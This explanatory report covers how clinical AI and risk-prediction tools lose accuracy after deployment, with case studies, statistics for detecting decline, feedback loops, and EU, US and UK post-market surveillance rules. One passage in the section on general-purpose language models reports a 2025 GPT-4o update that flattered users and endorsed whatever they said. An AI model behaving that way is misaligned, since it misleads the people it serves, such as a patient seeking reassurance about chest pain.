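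By 2020, the model was also overestimating risk by about a quarter. Its average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Recalibrating the estimates would not have raised the positive predictive value, because the same patients would still have been in the top tenth.

Kolla and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift in the model's inputs. Nineteen inputs had shifted, including phone consultations, office visits and hospital admissions, but a model retrained without them drifted just as much. That result makes sense if the main change was in the outcome.

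The researchers associate the drift mainly with the pandemic, but the timing is less clear. The largest single step in the table is between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. The outcomes for the 2019 scores run to March 2020, so most of that period came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. They compared 2016 with 2018, 2019 with 2020, and 2016 with 2020, so neither of the two shorter comparisons includes this step.

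The VA also judges the quality of its care by counting how many high-risk patients have a palliative care visit. Parikh, who worked on both this study and the Penn Medicine one, told HMP Global Learning Network that the share of false positives among high-risk veterans receiving palliative care rose from 61% to 69%. Such care can help people who are not about to die, but the measure no longer describes the group it is meant to. The researchers began their analysis in January 2023 and published it in August 2025, more than five years after the figures first dropped.

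### Mammography after a software upgrade

The case that Rotalinti and colleagues cite involved Mia, a mammography tool made by the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies. Mia gives each screening examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score is above a threshold. Researchers tested version 2.0.1 on 55,916 stored examinations from a Scottish screening service, taken between April 2016 and March 2019. The service had not used Mia on these women, so the errors did not affect their care.

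The tool initially performed poorly on the service's data. At the manufacturer's standard threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. It ranked the examinations very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, so the threshold was the main problem. Kheiron used a sample of the local data to set a new threshold.

Results at the new threshold showed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on images from four of the five mammography machines, on dates that differed from machine to machine. Data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed, and the reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before and 87.9% after, so the women screened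 had not changed in a way that affected a radiologist's reading.

A change in the population was an unlikely explanation because it would probably have affected all the machines at once, and they were upgraded at different times. The researchers had this evidence only because the service had kept the software version with every image.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. Too few cancers had been found since the upgrades to set a reliable threshold, so Kheiron needed 35 extra cancer cases from one of the upgraded machines. On examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia had a recall rate of 13.0% and a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first reader. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds.

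The study appeared in 2023, at least four years after the upgrades. If Mia had been in live use, the rising number of recalls would have been obvious much sooner. A fault that reduced recalls could have lasted longer, because missed cancers take time to discover.

### Risk estimates that slowly became too high

The VA's overestimates resemble those in older studies of models for kidney injury and heart surgery. Those models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted risks became less accurate.

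In a dissertation at Vanderbilt University, Sharon Davis used VA hospital records to compare seven kinds of model that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay. Davis trained the models on 2003 admissions and tested them on admissions up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a critique of one-off testing, reports that the c-statistic (here the same as AUROC) stayed at around 0.75, but calibration worsened for every model and the overestimates of risk grew over the years.

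During that time the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Patients became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Such changes would normally raise a model's predictions, but the actual risk was falling. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks drifted less than the regression models.

EuroSCORE, a statistical score that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, drifted further. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

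| | Predicted deaths per 1,000 operations | Actual deaths per 1,000 operations | Ratio of actual to predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 56 | 41 | 0.73 |
| End of the period | 76 | 28 | 0.37 |

By the end, a surgical unit that compared its deaths with the number EuroSCORE predicted would be seriously misled. A unit with 56 deaths per 1,000 operations, twice the average rate, would appear to be doing better than expected, because EuroSCORE would predict 76 for patients of average risk.

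In both cases, researchers found the drift in records covering about ten years. The kidney models were research models, so nobody needed to switch them off. EuroSCORE's predictions were already too high at the start of the period, so its results reflect both an initial mismatch and a real decline.

Other tools have held up better. Guan and colleagues cite a study of four models that predict death in hospital, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained useful for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Researchers who followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium found no significant change in AUROC over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change the models' clinical usefulness. The researchers judged usefulness with decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alerts against unnecessary ones.

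### Non-clinical cases from general-purpose language models

The following cases did not come from clinical use, but they involve the kind of foundation model on which clinical tools run.

Guan and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation which found that the behaviour of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had changed between versions on tasks including writing code, solving mathematical problems and answering sensitive questions. GPT-4 had also become worse at following users' instructions. The evaluation shows how easily a change in behaviour can be mistaken for a loss of ability. In the first version of the mathematical test, the models had to say whether numbers were prime, and every number was prime. A model that switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no would therefore appear to have lost nearly all its skill, even if it had never been able to tell primes from other numbers. Including composite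 numbers would have exposed this.

Medical tests have the same weakness. If every case in a fixed test set has the disease, a tool that starts flagging everyone will appear to improve.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was excessively flattering and tended to endorse whatever users told it. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company's tests before release had not included a specific test for flattery. A tool that advises patients could, with the same fault, agree with someone who says their chest pain is only indigestion.

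In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had lowered the quality of some of its Claude models' answers since August. The bugs were in the systems that run the models. Users had complained for weeks, but the company's own evaluations had not clearly shown the problem, and the bugs affected different users at different times. Anthropic had not released a new version of the affected models, so a hospital whose tool used one of them would have had no update to prompt a test, and most of the tool's answers would have been normal.

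### Who noticed, and after how long

The table below covers six clinical declines and three non-clinical cases. It omits the sepsis model's poor results in 2018 and 2019 and Mia's results with its original threshold, because they are evidence of poor transfer rather than decline. The delay is the time from the change to the hospital's or company's response, or to publication if researchers found the problem.

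| Tool | What changed | Size | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | Covid-19 patients arrived and elective patients left | Alerts up 43%; accuracy unknown | Nurses at the University of Michigan, from their workload | Three to four weeks |
| Conversation Connect | Fewer blood tests, more video appointments | False negative rate from 41.0% to 57.5% | Researchers, from stored records and deaths | About two years |
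| VA risk score | Fewer patients were admitted or died | Positive predictive value from 18.3% to 14.3% | Researchers, from stored records | More than five years |
| Mia mammography tool | Software upgrade on the machines | Recall rate roughly tripled | Researchers, from stored images | At least four years; not in live use |
| Kidney injury models | Fewer injuries, older patients | Growing overestimates; AUROC stable | Researchers, from stored records | Up to 14 years; research models |
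| EuroSCORE | Fewer deaths after heart surgery | Predicted deaths from 1.4 to 2.7 times actual deaths | Researchers, from national surgical data | Up to ten years or more |
| GPT-4 (non-clinical) | New versions of the model | Varied by task | Researchers, by repeating questions | Months |
| GPT-4o (non-clinical) | An update by OpenAI | Excessive flattery | Users, from its answers | Days |
| Claude (non-clinical) | Three bugs in Anthropic's systems | Lower quality in some answers | Users, from its answers | About a month |

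Within days or weeks, users noticed the problems that were visible in their daily work. The clinical declines that took years to emerge could be found only by comparing many predictions with later outcomes, or many images with their equipment records. None of the published accounts of the six clinical cases credits the manufacturer or an incident report with discovering the problem.

The table can include only failures that someone detected and published, so it cannot show how common declines are. Researchers at the University of Michigan, Penn Medicine and the VA have access to linked records, as did the team in Scotland. A small hospital may have the same tools but no one to study them. Babic and colleagues similarly suggest that the manufacturers with the most incident reports at the FDA may simply be the most diligent.

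Three of the six clinical cases involve data from 2020, when researchers had a strong reason to look for changes. Slow declines in ordinary years attract less attention. None of the six involves an AI scribe, but a scribe that began leaving out more details would be difficult to catch. Someone would have to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the consultations, then do it again months later.

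Declines may also be more likely to be published than stable results, because a hospital that checks its sepsis model every month and finds nothing wrong has little reason to write a paper about it.

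## How small a decline can be detected, and from what data

A hospital that checks its sepsis model every month and finds nothing wrong may have a stable model, or it may have too few sepsis patients to detect a change. Suppose a tool finds 90% of patients with a disease, and the hospital investigates whenever the observed figure is below 85%. If each check includes 50 patients with the disease, the hospital will investigate 12% of the time when the tool hasn't changed, and 48% of the time when the tool now finds only 85% of patients with the disease.

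How well a check detects a decline depends on the size of the decline, the number of patients with a verified outcome, and the false-alarm rate and delay that staff will accept. Improving one of these usually makes another worse.

### Counting patients with the disease

Only patients who have the disease provide information about sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is p and the check includes n diseased patients, the observed sensitivity has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Call the old sensitivity p₀ and the new, lower one p₁. To limit false alarms to 5%, the hospital sets its alarm line 1.645 standard errors below p₀. To catch a real fall 80% of the time, it needs p₁ to be 0.842 standard errors below the alarm line. The gap between p₀ and p₁ has to cover both distances, which gives

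n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the square roots are 0.300 and 0.357. The numerator is 0.494 + 0.301, or about 0.794, and dividing it by 0.05 gives 15.88. Squaring that gives just over 252, so the hospital needs 253 patients with the disease. The alarm goes off if the tool finds 219 or fewer of them.

| Fall in sensitivity | Patients with the disease | All patients, at 10% prevalence | All patients, at 1% prevalence |
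|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 88% | 1,471 | 14,710 | 147,100 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 2,530 | 25,300 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the decline, so detecting a decline less than half as large takes almost six times as many patients. A clinic that screens 500 people a month at 1% prevalence sees five with the disease, so it would need more than four years to see the 253 diseased patients required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. If the clinic accepted only a 1% chance of a false alarm and wanted to catch the fall 90% of the time, it would need 535. These figures are for a single check, and repeating the check every month raises the number of false alarms unless the clinic adjusts for it.

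Detecting a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% also takes 253 patients, but these are patients without the disease, and the same clinic sees that many in about two weeks. This is one reason staff tend to notice extra alerts long before anyone notices missed cases.

The formula treats the old figure of 90% as exactly known, which it rarely is. If it came from a study of 100 diseased patients, the true value could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate a test against a fixed minimum, like the one above, from a test against the tool's own earlier performance. The second kind has to allow for chance in both periods:

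n in each period = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two sensitivities, 87.5%. The study needs about 540 diseased patients in each period, which at 1% prevalence means about 108,000 patients across both periods.

Dolin and colleagues also let the hospital set a tolerated loss, which makes clinical sense but requires more patients. If the hospital accepts 88% sensitivity and wants an alarm only below that, it needs 775 diseased patients to detect a tool with 85% sensitivity.

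Both tests from Dolin and colleagues assume that the tool's performance has not declined, and a small study will usually fail to reject that assumption. With 50 diseased patients and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, a hospital would detect a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% only about a fifth of the time. Dolin and colleagues recommend the comparison with earlier performance for demonstrating that a tool has kept its performance, but the absence of an alarm cannot demonstrate that. To show stability, a manufacturer has to assume instead that sensitivity has fallen to 85% and collect enough data to reject that assumption. This takes 283 diseased patients if sensitivity is still 90%.

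The baseline should also come from the setting in which the hospital uses the tool. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve models, each predicting whether a laboratory test would come back abnormal. The models ran for five weeks in Stanford's live record system, and no clinician saw their predictions. All twelve had a lower AUROC than in tests on stored records, by 0.01 to 0.08. The sodium model's AUROC dropped from 0.79 to 0.71. *DEPLOYR* suggests drift, mismatches between the stored and live data, and data missing at the moment of prediction as possible reasons. A hospital that used the stored-record figures as its baseline might mistake this poor transfer to live use for a decline.

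### Declines that an average hides

Suppose a hospital upgrades one scanner, which serves a tenth of its patients, and the tool's sensitivity on that scanner drops from 90% to 70%. Overall sensitivity then falls to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70%, or 88%. Detecting that two-point fall takes about 1,470 diseased patients.

If the hospital tests the upgraded scanner separately, the formula gives 20 diseased patients, which the hospital would reach after about 200 diseased patients overall. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives a 76% chance of detecting the fall with 20 patients, and 25 are enough for 80%. Even so, the separate test needs only about a sixth as many patients as a combined test.

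The hospital probably does not know in advance which scanner will cause trouble. If it has ten scanners and tests each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the requirement to about 34 diseased patients per scanner, or 340 overall. That is still far fewer than 1,470, so recording the scanner, site and software version for each patient reduces the number of patients needed by much more than the extra tests increase it.

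Nobody can list every group in advance, though. Dolin and colleagues propose searching for the group, above some minimum size, in which performance has fallen the most. Some group will always look worst by chance, so the finding needs confirming in new patients. They also suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the combination of patient characteristics and correctness has changed. This test can detect a loss in one group that is canceled out in overall accuracy by a gain in another. It can also raise an alarm when the mix of patients has changed but the tool is as accurate as before in every group.

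### Late and selective verification

The calculations so far assume that the hospital knows who had the disease. A hospital cannot score *Conversation Connect*'s predictions for 180 days, so if it needs five months to see enough patients who go on to die, the check will take about eleven months.

Late diagnoses can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. In breast screening, women whom a tool flags have further tests within weeks, but a missed cancer may be discovered only years later. Suppose the tool finds 85 of 100 cancers, and five of the 15 it missed are diagnosed within a year. The hospital's records then show that the tool found 85 of 90 cancers, a sensitivity of 94% instead of 85%. A fair comparison between two groups of patients therefore needs the same length of follow-up for both.

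Corbin and colleagues wrote software that stores each prediction and checks the patient's record when the outcome should be known, for example 30 days after discharge for a model that predicts readmission. This removes clerical delay, but hospitals must still wait for the outcome to occur. They can shorten the wait by using a substitute outcome that arrives earlier. Dolin and colleagues give as examples billing codes, laboratory results, and 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission, but warn that the link between the substitute and the real outcome may weaken over time. The choice of outcome can also determine how well a tool appears to perform, as it did in the dispute over Epic's sepsis model.

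Selective verification is a harder problem. Doctors usually order a biopsy or a further scan for patients the tool has flagged, and for only a few of the others. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and the tool flags 80 of them. Doctors verify everyone flagged and a random tenth of the rest, so they find two of the 20 missed cases. Sensitivity calculated from the confirmed cases is then 80 of 82, or 98%. If the tool deteriorates and flags only 60 of the 100, doctors find four of the 40 missed cases. The calculated sensitivity is then 60 of 64, or 94%, a fall of four points when true sensitivity has fallen by 20.

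Statisticians have studied this effect, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. The correction is simple if the hospital chose the verified patients at random and knows what share it chose. If it verified one in ten of the patients without a flag, each one verified counts as ten, so two missed cases become 20, and the estimated sensitivity is 80 out of 100.

The correction removes the bias but leaves a very uncertain estimate. If the tool's specificity is 90%, it does not flag 8,930 of the patients, and verifying a tenth of them means checking 893 people to find about two missed cases. There is a 12% chance that the hospital will find none and estimate the sensitivity at 100%. Doctors would also not biopsy hundreds of apparently healthy people just to check the tool. Random verification is practical mainly where the reference standard is harmless, such as a second reading of a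 scan or a phone call a year later.

### How effective treatment makes an alert look false

Even complete and prompt verification can give misleading results if the tool affects the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 will develop sepsis unless treated early. The tool raises 180 alerts, 90 of them for patients among those 100, and early treatment prevents sepsis in two-thirds of such patients.

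| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat every patient with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 180 | 180 |
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 90 | 30 |
| Alerts that look false | 90 | 150 |
| Sepsis without an alert | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 50% | 17% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 75% |

The tool is identical in both columns, but in the second it has helped to prevent 60 cases of sepsis, each of which is recorded as a false alarm. A hospital where doctors ignore the alerts, only 40 patients are heading for sepsis, and a much worse tool catches 30 of them with 180 alerts would have exactly the same records of alerts and outcomes as the second column. Nobody could use those records alone to tell the two tools apart.

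Lenert, Matheny and Walsh point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019) that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model appears to degrade. Refitting it to recent data may be a mistake. A model retrained on the second column would predict a 17% risk of sepsis for patients with these warning signs, instead of 50%. It might then stop raising alerts for them, and doctors might stop treating them early.

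*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* models the size of the effect from how much an alert raises a patient's chance of treatment and the chance that the treatment works. If doctors in the example acted on only half the alerts, 60 alerts would be followed by sepsis, and the apparent sensitivity would be 60 out of 70, or 86%. If they came to trust the tool and began acting on all its alerts, its apparent sensitivity would drop to 75% even though the tool had not changed.

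Doctors' loss of trust in a tool can hide a real decline in its sensitivity. If true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and doctors notice and stop acting on the alerts, apparent sensitivity can rise from 75% to 80%. Monitoring becomes harder still if doctors also begin treating more patients who had no alert, perhaps because of a new guideline or another AI tool, since some of the missed cases then disappear from the records too.

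Some predictions help cause the outcome they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model trained on older records puts the patient's chance of survival at 9%. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with a chance of at least 10%, so this patient does not get it and dies. The death agrees with the prediction. If ECMO would have given such patients a 25% chance, the records would not show it, because none of them received it.

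Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated retraining a model on records that its own predictions had influenced. They used 31,269 intensive care stays and assumed that whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the clinician believed it, the patient's record would show a death. The model's false positive rate started at 20% and rose with repeated updates. Its AUROC stayed stable because it still ranked patients in much the same order. In another run, a model that was never updated outperformed one retrained every year on the affected records.

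Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is a worst case, and the loop was much weaker when simulated clinicians were sceptical of the model. They found that developers could limit the damage by retraining without any patients the model had flagged. To detect the loop, they suggest checking whether the share of positive outcomes that the model predicted has risen since release. This works for self-fulfilling predictions, but in the sepsis example the share falls from 90% to 75%, so the check would find nothing.

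### Withholding a random share of alerts

The most direct way to measure the accuracy of a tool that changes outcomes is to hide its output from doctors for some patients, chosen at random. The tool still calculates scores for these patients, which can then be compared with outcomes it did not affect. Corbin and colleagues built this option into the Stanford software, although their published test was silent, meaning that no doctor saw any output.

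Withholding alerts harms some patients. In the sepsis example, a hospital that wanted to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would need 253 sepsis cases in the group without alerts, so that group would need 2,530 patients. At 90% sensitivity, the tool would have raised correct alerts for about 228 of the 253, and early treatment would have prevented sepsis in about 152 of those.

The hospital can greatly reduce the number of people who develop preventable sepsis by withholding only a random sample of alerts. It can count missed cases among all its patients, because a patient for whom the tool raises no alert gets the same care whether or not the hospital is withholding alerts. It needs to withhold alerts only to count the correct ones. For example, among 5,000 patients, the tool misses 50 cases and raises 900 alerts, of which 450 are correct. If the hospital withholds a random tenth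 of the alerts, about 45 of those 90 patients develop sepsis, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of about 450 correct alerts. The sensitivity estimate is about as precise as the one from 2,530 patients, but about 30 people develop preventable sepsis instead of 152. This assumes that doctors do not treat patients less carefully when there is no alert.

Thirty preventable cases is still a serious harm. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) set out the objection that a doctor with access to an accurate score owes it to the patient to consider it, and that withholding it serves other people's interests. Researchers normally justify randomising patients by genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that this justification is not available here, because if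 the score has been shown to help, there is no uncertainty, and if it does not help, there is no reason to use it.

They reply that the alternatives also harm patients. If a hospital never updates its model, the scores get worse for everyone. If it updates the model on affected records, the new model will underestimate risk for the patients the old score helped. Patients without a score can still get every treatment, and their doctors still assess them as usual.

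They conclude that whether it is acceptable to withhold a tool's output from a random group of patients depends on the tool. SPARRA, a Scottish model, estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year, and family doctors see the scores monthly. Withholding these scores could be acceptable because no harm is imminent and the score is a small part of the doctor's decision. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they consider withholding alerts a gross violation of research ethics, because minutes can matter and patients are too ill to consent.

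That judgement assumes that the alerts help. At the University of Michigan, the first version of the sepsis model found few patients whom doctors were not already treating. Withholding a tenth of its alerts would have affected about 18 such patients over eleven months. The argument from uncertainty is also weaker than it seems, because few AI devices have had trials that measured patient outcomes, so usually nobody knows whether a tool helps. Even if a tool once passed such a trial, its benefit may be in doubt again after several years of drift.

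Asking patients for consent would protect their choice but distort the result, since volunteers differ from other patients. Chislett and colleagues suggest that a health service could instead withhold scores from whole hospitals or districts chosen at random, so that everyone treated in one place receives the same care. This design needs more patients in total, because people in the same hospital tend to resemble each other, and it may leave some areas with worse care. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept any randomisation, because similar patients might get different outputs and clinicians might lose trust in the model.

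### Adjusting for treatment

A hospital can also leave the alerts unchanged and adjust the data for the treatment that followed. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at the FDA, explain how in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. If doctors treat 90% of patients with a certain set of symptoms and a high score, the untreated 10% show what happens without treatment, so each of them counts ten times in the analysis. If doctors treat half of another group, each untreated patient in that group counts twice.

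The correction is valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. If doctors leave a flagged patient untreated because the patient looks well, and nobody writes that down, the untreated patients are healthier than the analysis assumes. The correction also requires that some patients of every kind go untreated. A trusted and accurate tool breaks this condition because doctors will treat nearly everyone it flags, so the correction works worst for the tools that affect outcomes most.

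Feng and colleagues tested the options on a simulated tool that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, where doctors could respond by booking a follow-up appointment. They raised the risk of readmission by 10 or 20 percentage points after the first 500 patients, for everyone or for a subgroup, and ran monitors with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

- A monitor that ignored treatment was erratic. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected all patients, partly because the apparent positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began using the tool. In other settings it was among the slowest.
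- Monitors that corrected for treatment and tracked the average predictive values were slower when the change affected few patients or was small.
- A monitor that looked for overconfident predictions in any of several groups of patients was consistently the most powerful of those that corrected for treatment. It can also go off because of a small group for whom the tool was never well calibrated.
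- Randomising which patients got an appointment sped up detection only when the change affected patients with appointments, who were the smaller group in ordinary care.

Feng and colleagues concluded that the third monitor, run on ordinary records without randomisation, was a reasonable choice for this tool. It does not require that some patients of every kind go untreated, but it still depends on complete records of the reasons for treatment, and nobody can verify from the data that those records are complete. In an earlier study, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used simulations to examine how clinicians' excessive trust in a model may delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

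Lenert and colleagues favour including treatments in the prediction model, so that it estimates a patient's risk with and without each one. Chislett and colleagues reply that hospitals seldom record treatments and the reasons for them well enough for this. They therefore consider withholding scores from some patients the only workable way to update many models.

### Getting more from each verified case

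Verified outcomes are scarce, so it matters which patients' outcomes a hospital verifies. Dolin and colleagues recommend tests that are statistically valid and "label-efficient", meaning they need few verified outcomes. They propose that a hospital first test for changes in the data. If it finds a significant change, it tests the tool's performance, and if performance has fallen, it looks for the groups affected.

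Checking outcomes only after a first test detects a change saves work only if that test can run without verified outcomes, as a comparison of patients' ages or scan images can. But concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, may leave the inputs themselves unchanged, so a hospital relying on such a comparison could miss it. Verifying outcomes for a modest random sample of cases every month, whether or not the inputs have changed, guards against this.

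Verifying a larger share of the patients most likely to be missed cases can make the estimate more precise without enlarging the sample. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the hospital verified 893 of the 8,930 unflagged patients to estimate how many cases the tool had missed. The true number was 20, and the estimate had a standard error of about 13. Suppose 15 of the missed cases are among the 893 unflagged patients with scores closest to the threshold. If the hospital verifies 327 patients from that group and 566 of the others, and weights each by the inverse of their chance of selection, the standard error drops to about 10. A simple random sample would need about 1,600 patients to reach the same standard error.

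This gain depends on the tool still ranking patients sensibly. Penn Medicine's cancer model scored patients without recent blood tests far below its threshold, so a hospital that concentrated its verification near the threshold would have checked very few of them. A hospital therefore needs to keep randomly checking some of the patients with the lowest risk scores, because the most dangerous errors would be among them.

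Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive tools and exclude language models, whose variable answers and rare severe errors call for other methods. They also assume that patients within each period are independent, and they do not correct for treatment that the tool prompted. Without that correction, a hospital could run a statistically valid test on the sepsis records in the table above, correctly find that apparent sensitivity had fallen, and still draw the wrong conclusion about the tool.

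Some methods do not use verified outcomes. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, researchers compared a tool that detects bleeding in the brain with five other models that read the same scans. When the other models disagreed with the tool, its answer was less certain, and radiologists could look at those cases more carefully. A hospital could track the monthly rate of disagreement at almost no cost. But if a new scanner caused all six models to make the same error, they would still agree, and only a radiologist or a later diagnosis would reveal the error.

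## Post-market clinical follow-up studies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, makes manufacturers responsible for clinical follow-up, and a post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) study is the most thorough way to carry it out. These studies work well for an implant that stays the same for years, but software may go through several versions before a study ends.

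### What European law requires

Part B of Annex XIV to the MDR (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) describes PMCF as a continuous process that updates the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer's assessment of whether clinical evidence supports the device's safety, performance and benefits. The manufacturer has to confirm safety and performance over the device's expected lifetime, look for unknown side effects and emerging risks, check that the benefits still outweigh the risks, and identify systematic misuse. The annex does not mention drift, but a manufacturer whose tool has become less accurate can no longer confirm its performance.

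The work follows a cycle:

1. The manufacturer writes a PMCF plan. It sets out the objectives, the methods, the reasons for choosing them and a timetable, and refers to the device's clinical evaluation and risk management.
2. It collects and analyses the data.
3. It writes a PMCF evaluation report, which becomes part of the clinical evaluation report and the technical documentation.
4. It updates the clinical evaluation and risk management. If the findings show a need for preventive or corrective measures, it must implement them.

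The annex distinguishes general methods, such as user feedback and literature searches, from specific methods, such as a PMCF study or a registry analysis. The distinction is important for AI tools because user feedback can miss their failures. Doctors at Penn Medicine could not have reported the prompts that *Conversation Connect* failed to show them, so only a specific method, comparing its predictions with deaths, would have revealed the problem.

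The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators chaired by the European Commission, publishes legally non-binding guidance on these duties. For each planned activity, MDCG's *Post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) Plan Template* (2020) requires the manufacturer to justify the sample size, endpoints, timescale and comparator, and to assess likely sources of bias. A retrospective survey with no statistical rationale is not acceptable. Evidence of continuing safety and performance should come from the device itself, because data on a similar product can only provide context.

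The manufacturer then uses MDCG's *Post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) Evaluation Report Template* (2020) to report positive and negative findings, explain any departure from the plan and describe the quality of the data. The report's conclusions may change the next plan.

In December 2025 the MDCG published MDCG 2025-10, its guidance on the wider surveillance system. Periodic safety update reports are covered in a separate document (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*). Surveillance findings must feed into risk management and clinical evaluation, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-10* (2026). Boldrick and Pugh (2025), in *EU MDCG Issues Guidance on Post-Market Surveillance Under MDR, IVDR*, highlight the guidance's advice to start planning while the device is still in development. This is good advice for AI manufacturers, because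 if a tool does not store its version number with each output, the missing data cannot be recovered later.

The MDR does not require a study of every device. BSI's *Clinical Masterclass PMCF under MDR* (2022), a presentation by a notified body, explains that a manufacturer may instead justify why PMCF is not applicable. The plan template requires post-market studies for implants and Class III devices that had no clinical investigation before release. For an AI tool in Class IIa or IIb, the manufacturer proposes the methods and the notified body judges whether they are adequate.

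Article 72 of the EU AI Act adds a monitoring duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act also requires hospitals that use such systems to keep their logs for at least six months, which is too short for many outcomes. If a breast screening service deletes its logs after six months, nobody can look up the tool's output for a woman whose cancer appears a year after her mammogram. *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Wery, 2026) describes a European agreement in spring 2026 that postpones the Act's dates and removes overlapping rules.

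### American and British counterparts

American law has no general equivalent of the PMCF duty. The FDA can require a post-approval study as a condition of premarket approval, but very few AI devices go through that process.

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers more AI tools. It lets the FDA order a study of a Class II or Class III device, including one cleared through 510(k), if the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The FDA can also order studies of devices with significant use in children, long-term implants, and life-supporting devices for use outside hospitals. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days and begin the study within 15 months. A sepsis alarm could meet the serious-consequences test, but the FDA would have to choose to order a study, and it has mostly done so after harm came to light, as with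 surgical mesh and metal hip implants.

There is little evidence on how often these studies finish on time. In 2015, GAO counted 313 post-approval studies that the FDA had ordered since January 2007. Manufacturers had completed 20% of them, 72% were still under way and 8% were inactive. Of 392 studies ordered under section 522 since May 2008, 88% were inactive, in many cases because the FDA had let companies combine studies or because the device was no longer on sale. Some of the ongoing studies were recent, so these figures do not show how many were late. They suggest that an order can take years to produce an answer, and an AI tool may have changed several times by then.

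Great Britain introduced stricter rules on 16 June 2025. They add a new Part 4A to the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (MHRA, *Medical devices*, 2025) and apply to devices placed on the market or put into service from that date, whatever certification the device holds (*Introduction and scope*, 2025, part of the same guidance). Every manufacturer needs a surveillance plan proportionate to the device's risk, and the plan must include objectives, data sources, methods of analysis, and patient and public engagement. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that manufacturers now have 15 days instead of 30 to notify the MHRA of an anticipated serious deterioration in health.

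### When the product changes during the study

Suppose a manufacturer plans a two-year PMCF study of a tool that detects a disease. The protocol sets a minimum sensitivity of 80%, and the tool passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity lies above that figure. The manufacturer releases two updates to the tool during the study.

| Months | Version in use | Patients with the disease | Found by the tool | Sensitivity |
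|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| 17 to 24 | 3 | 200 | 146 | 73% |
| All | | 600 | 510 | 85% |

The tool passes when all 600 patients are pooled, with an interval of 82% to 88%, but version 3, which hospitals now use, has an interval of 67% to 79%, entirely below the minimum. The pooled figure of 85% mixes results from three products. Pooling can also be unfair to the manufacturer, because the same 85% would understate the tool on sale if a good version had replaced a weak one.

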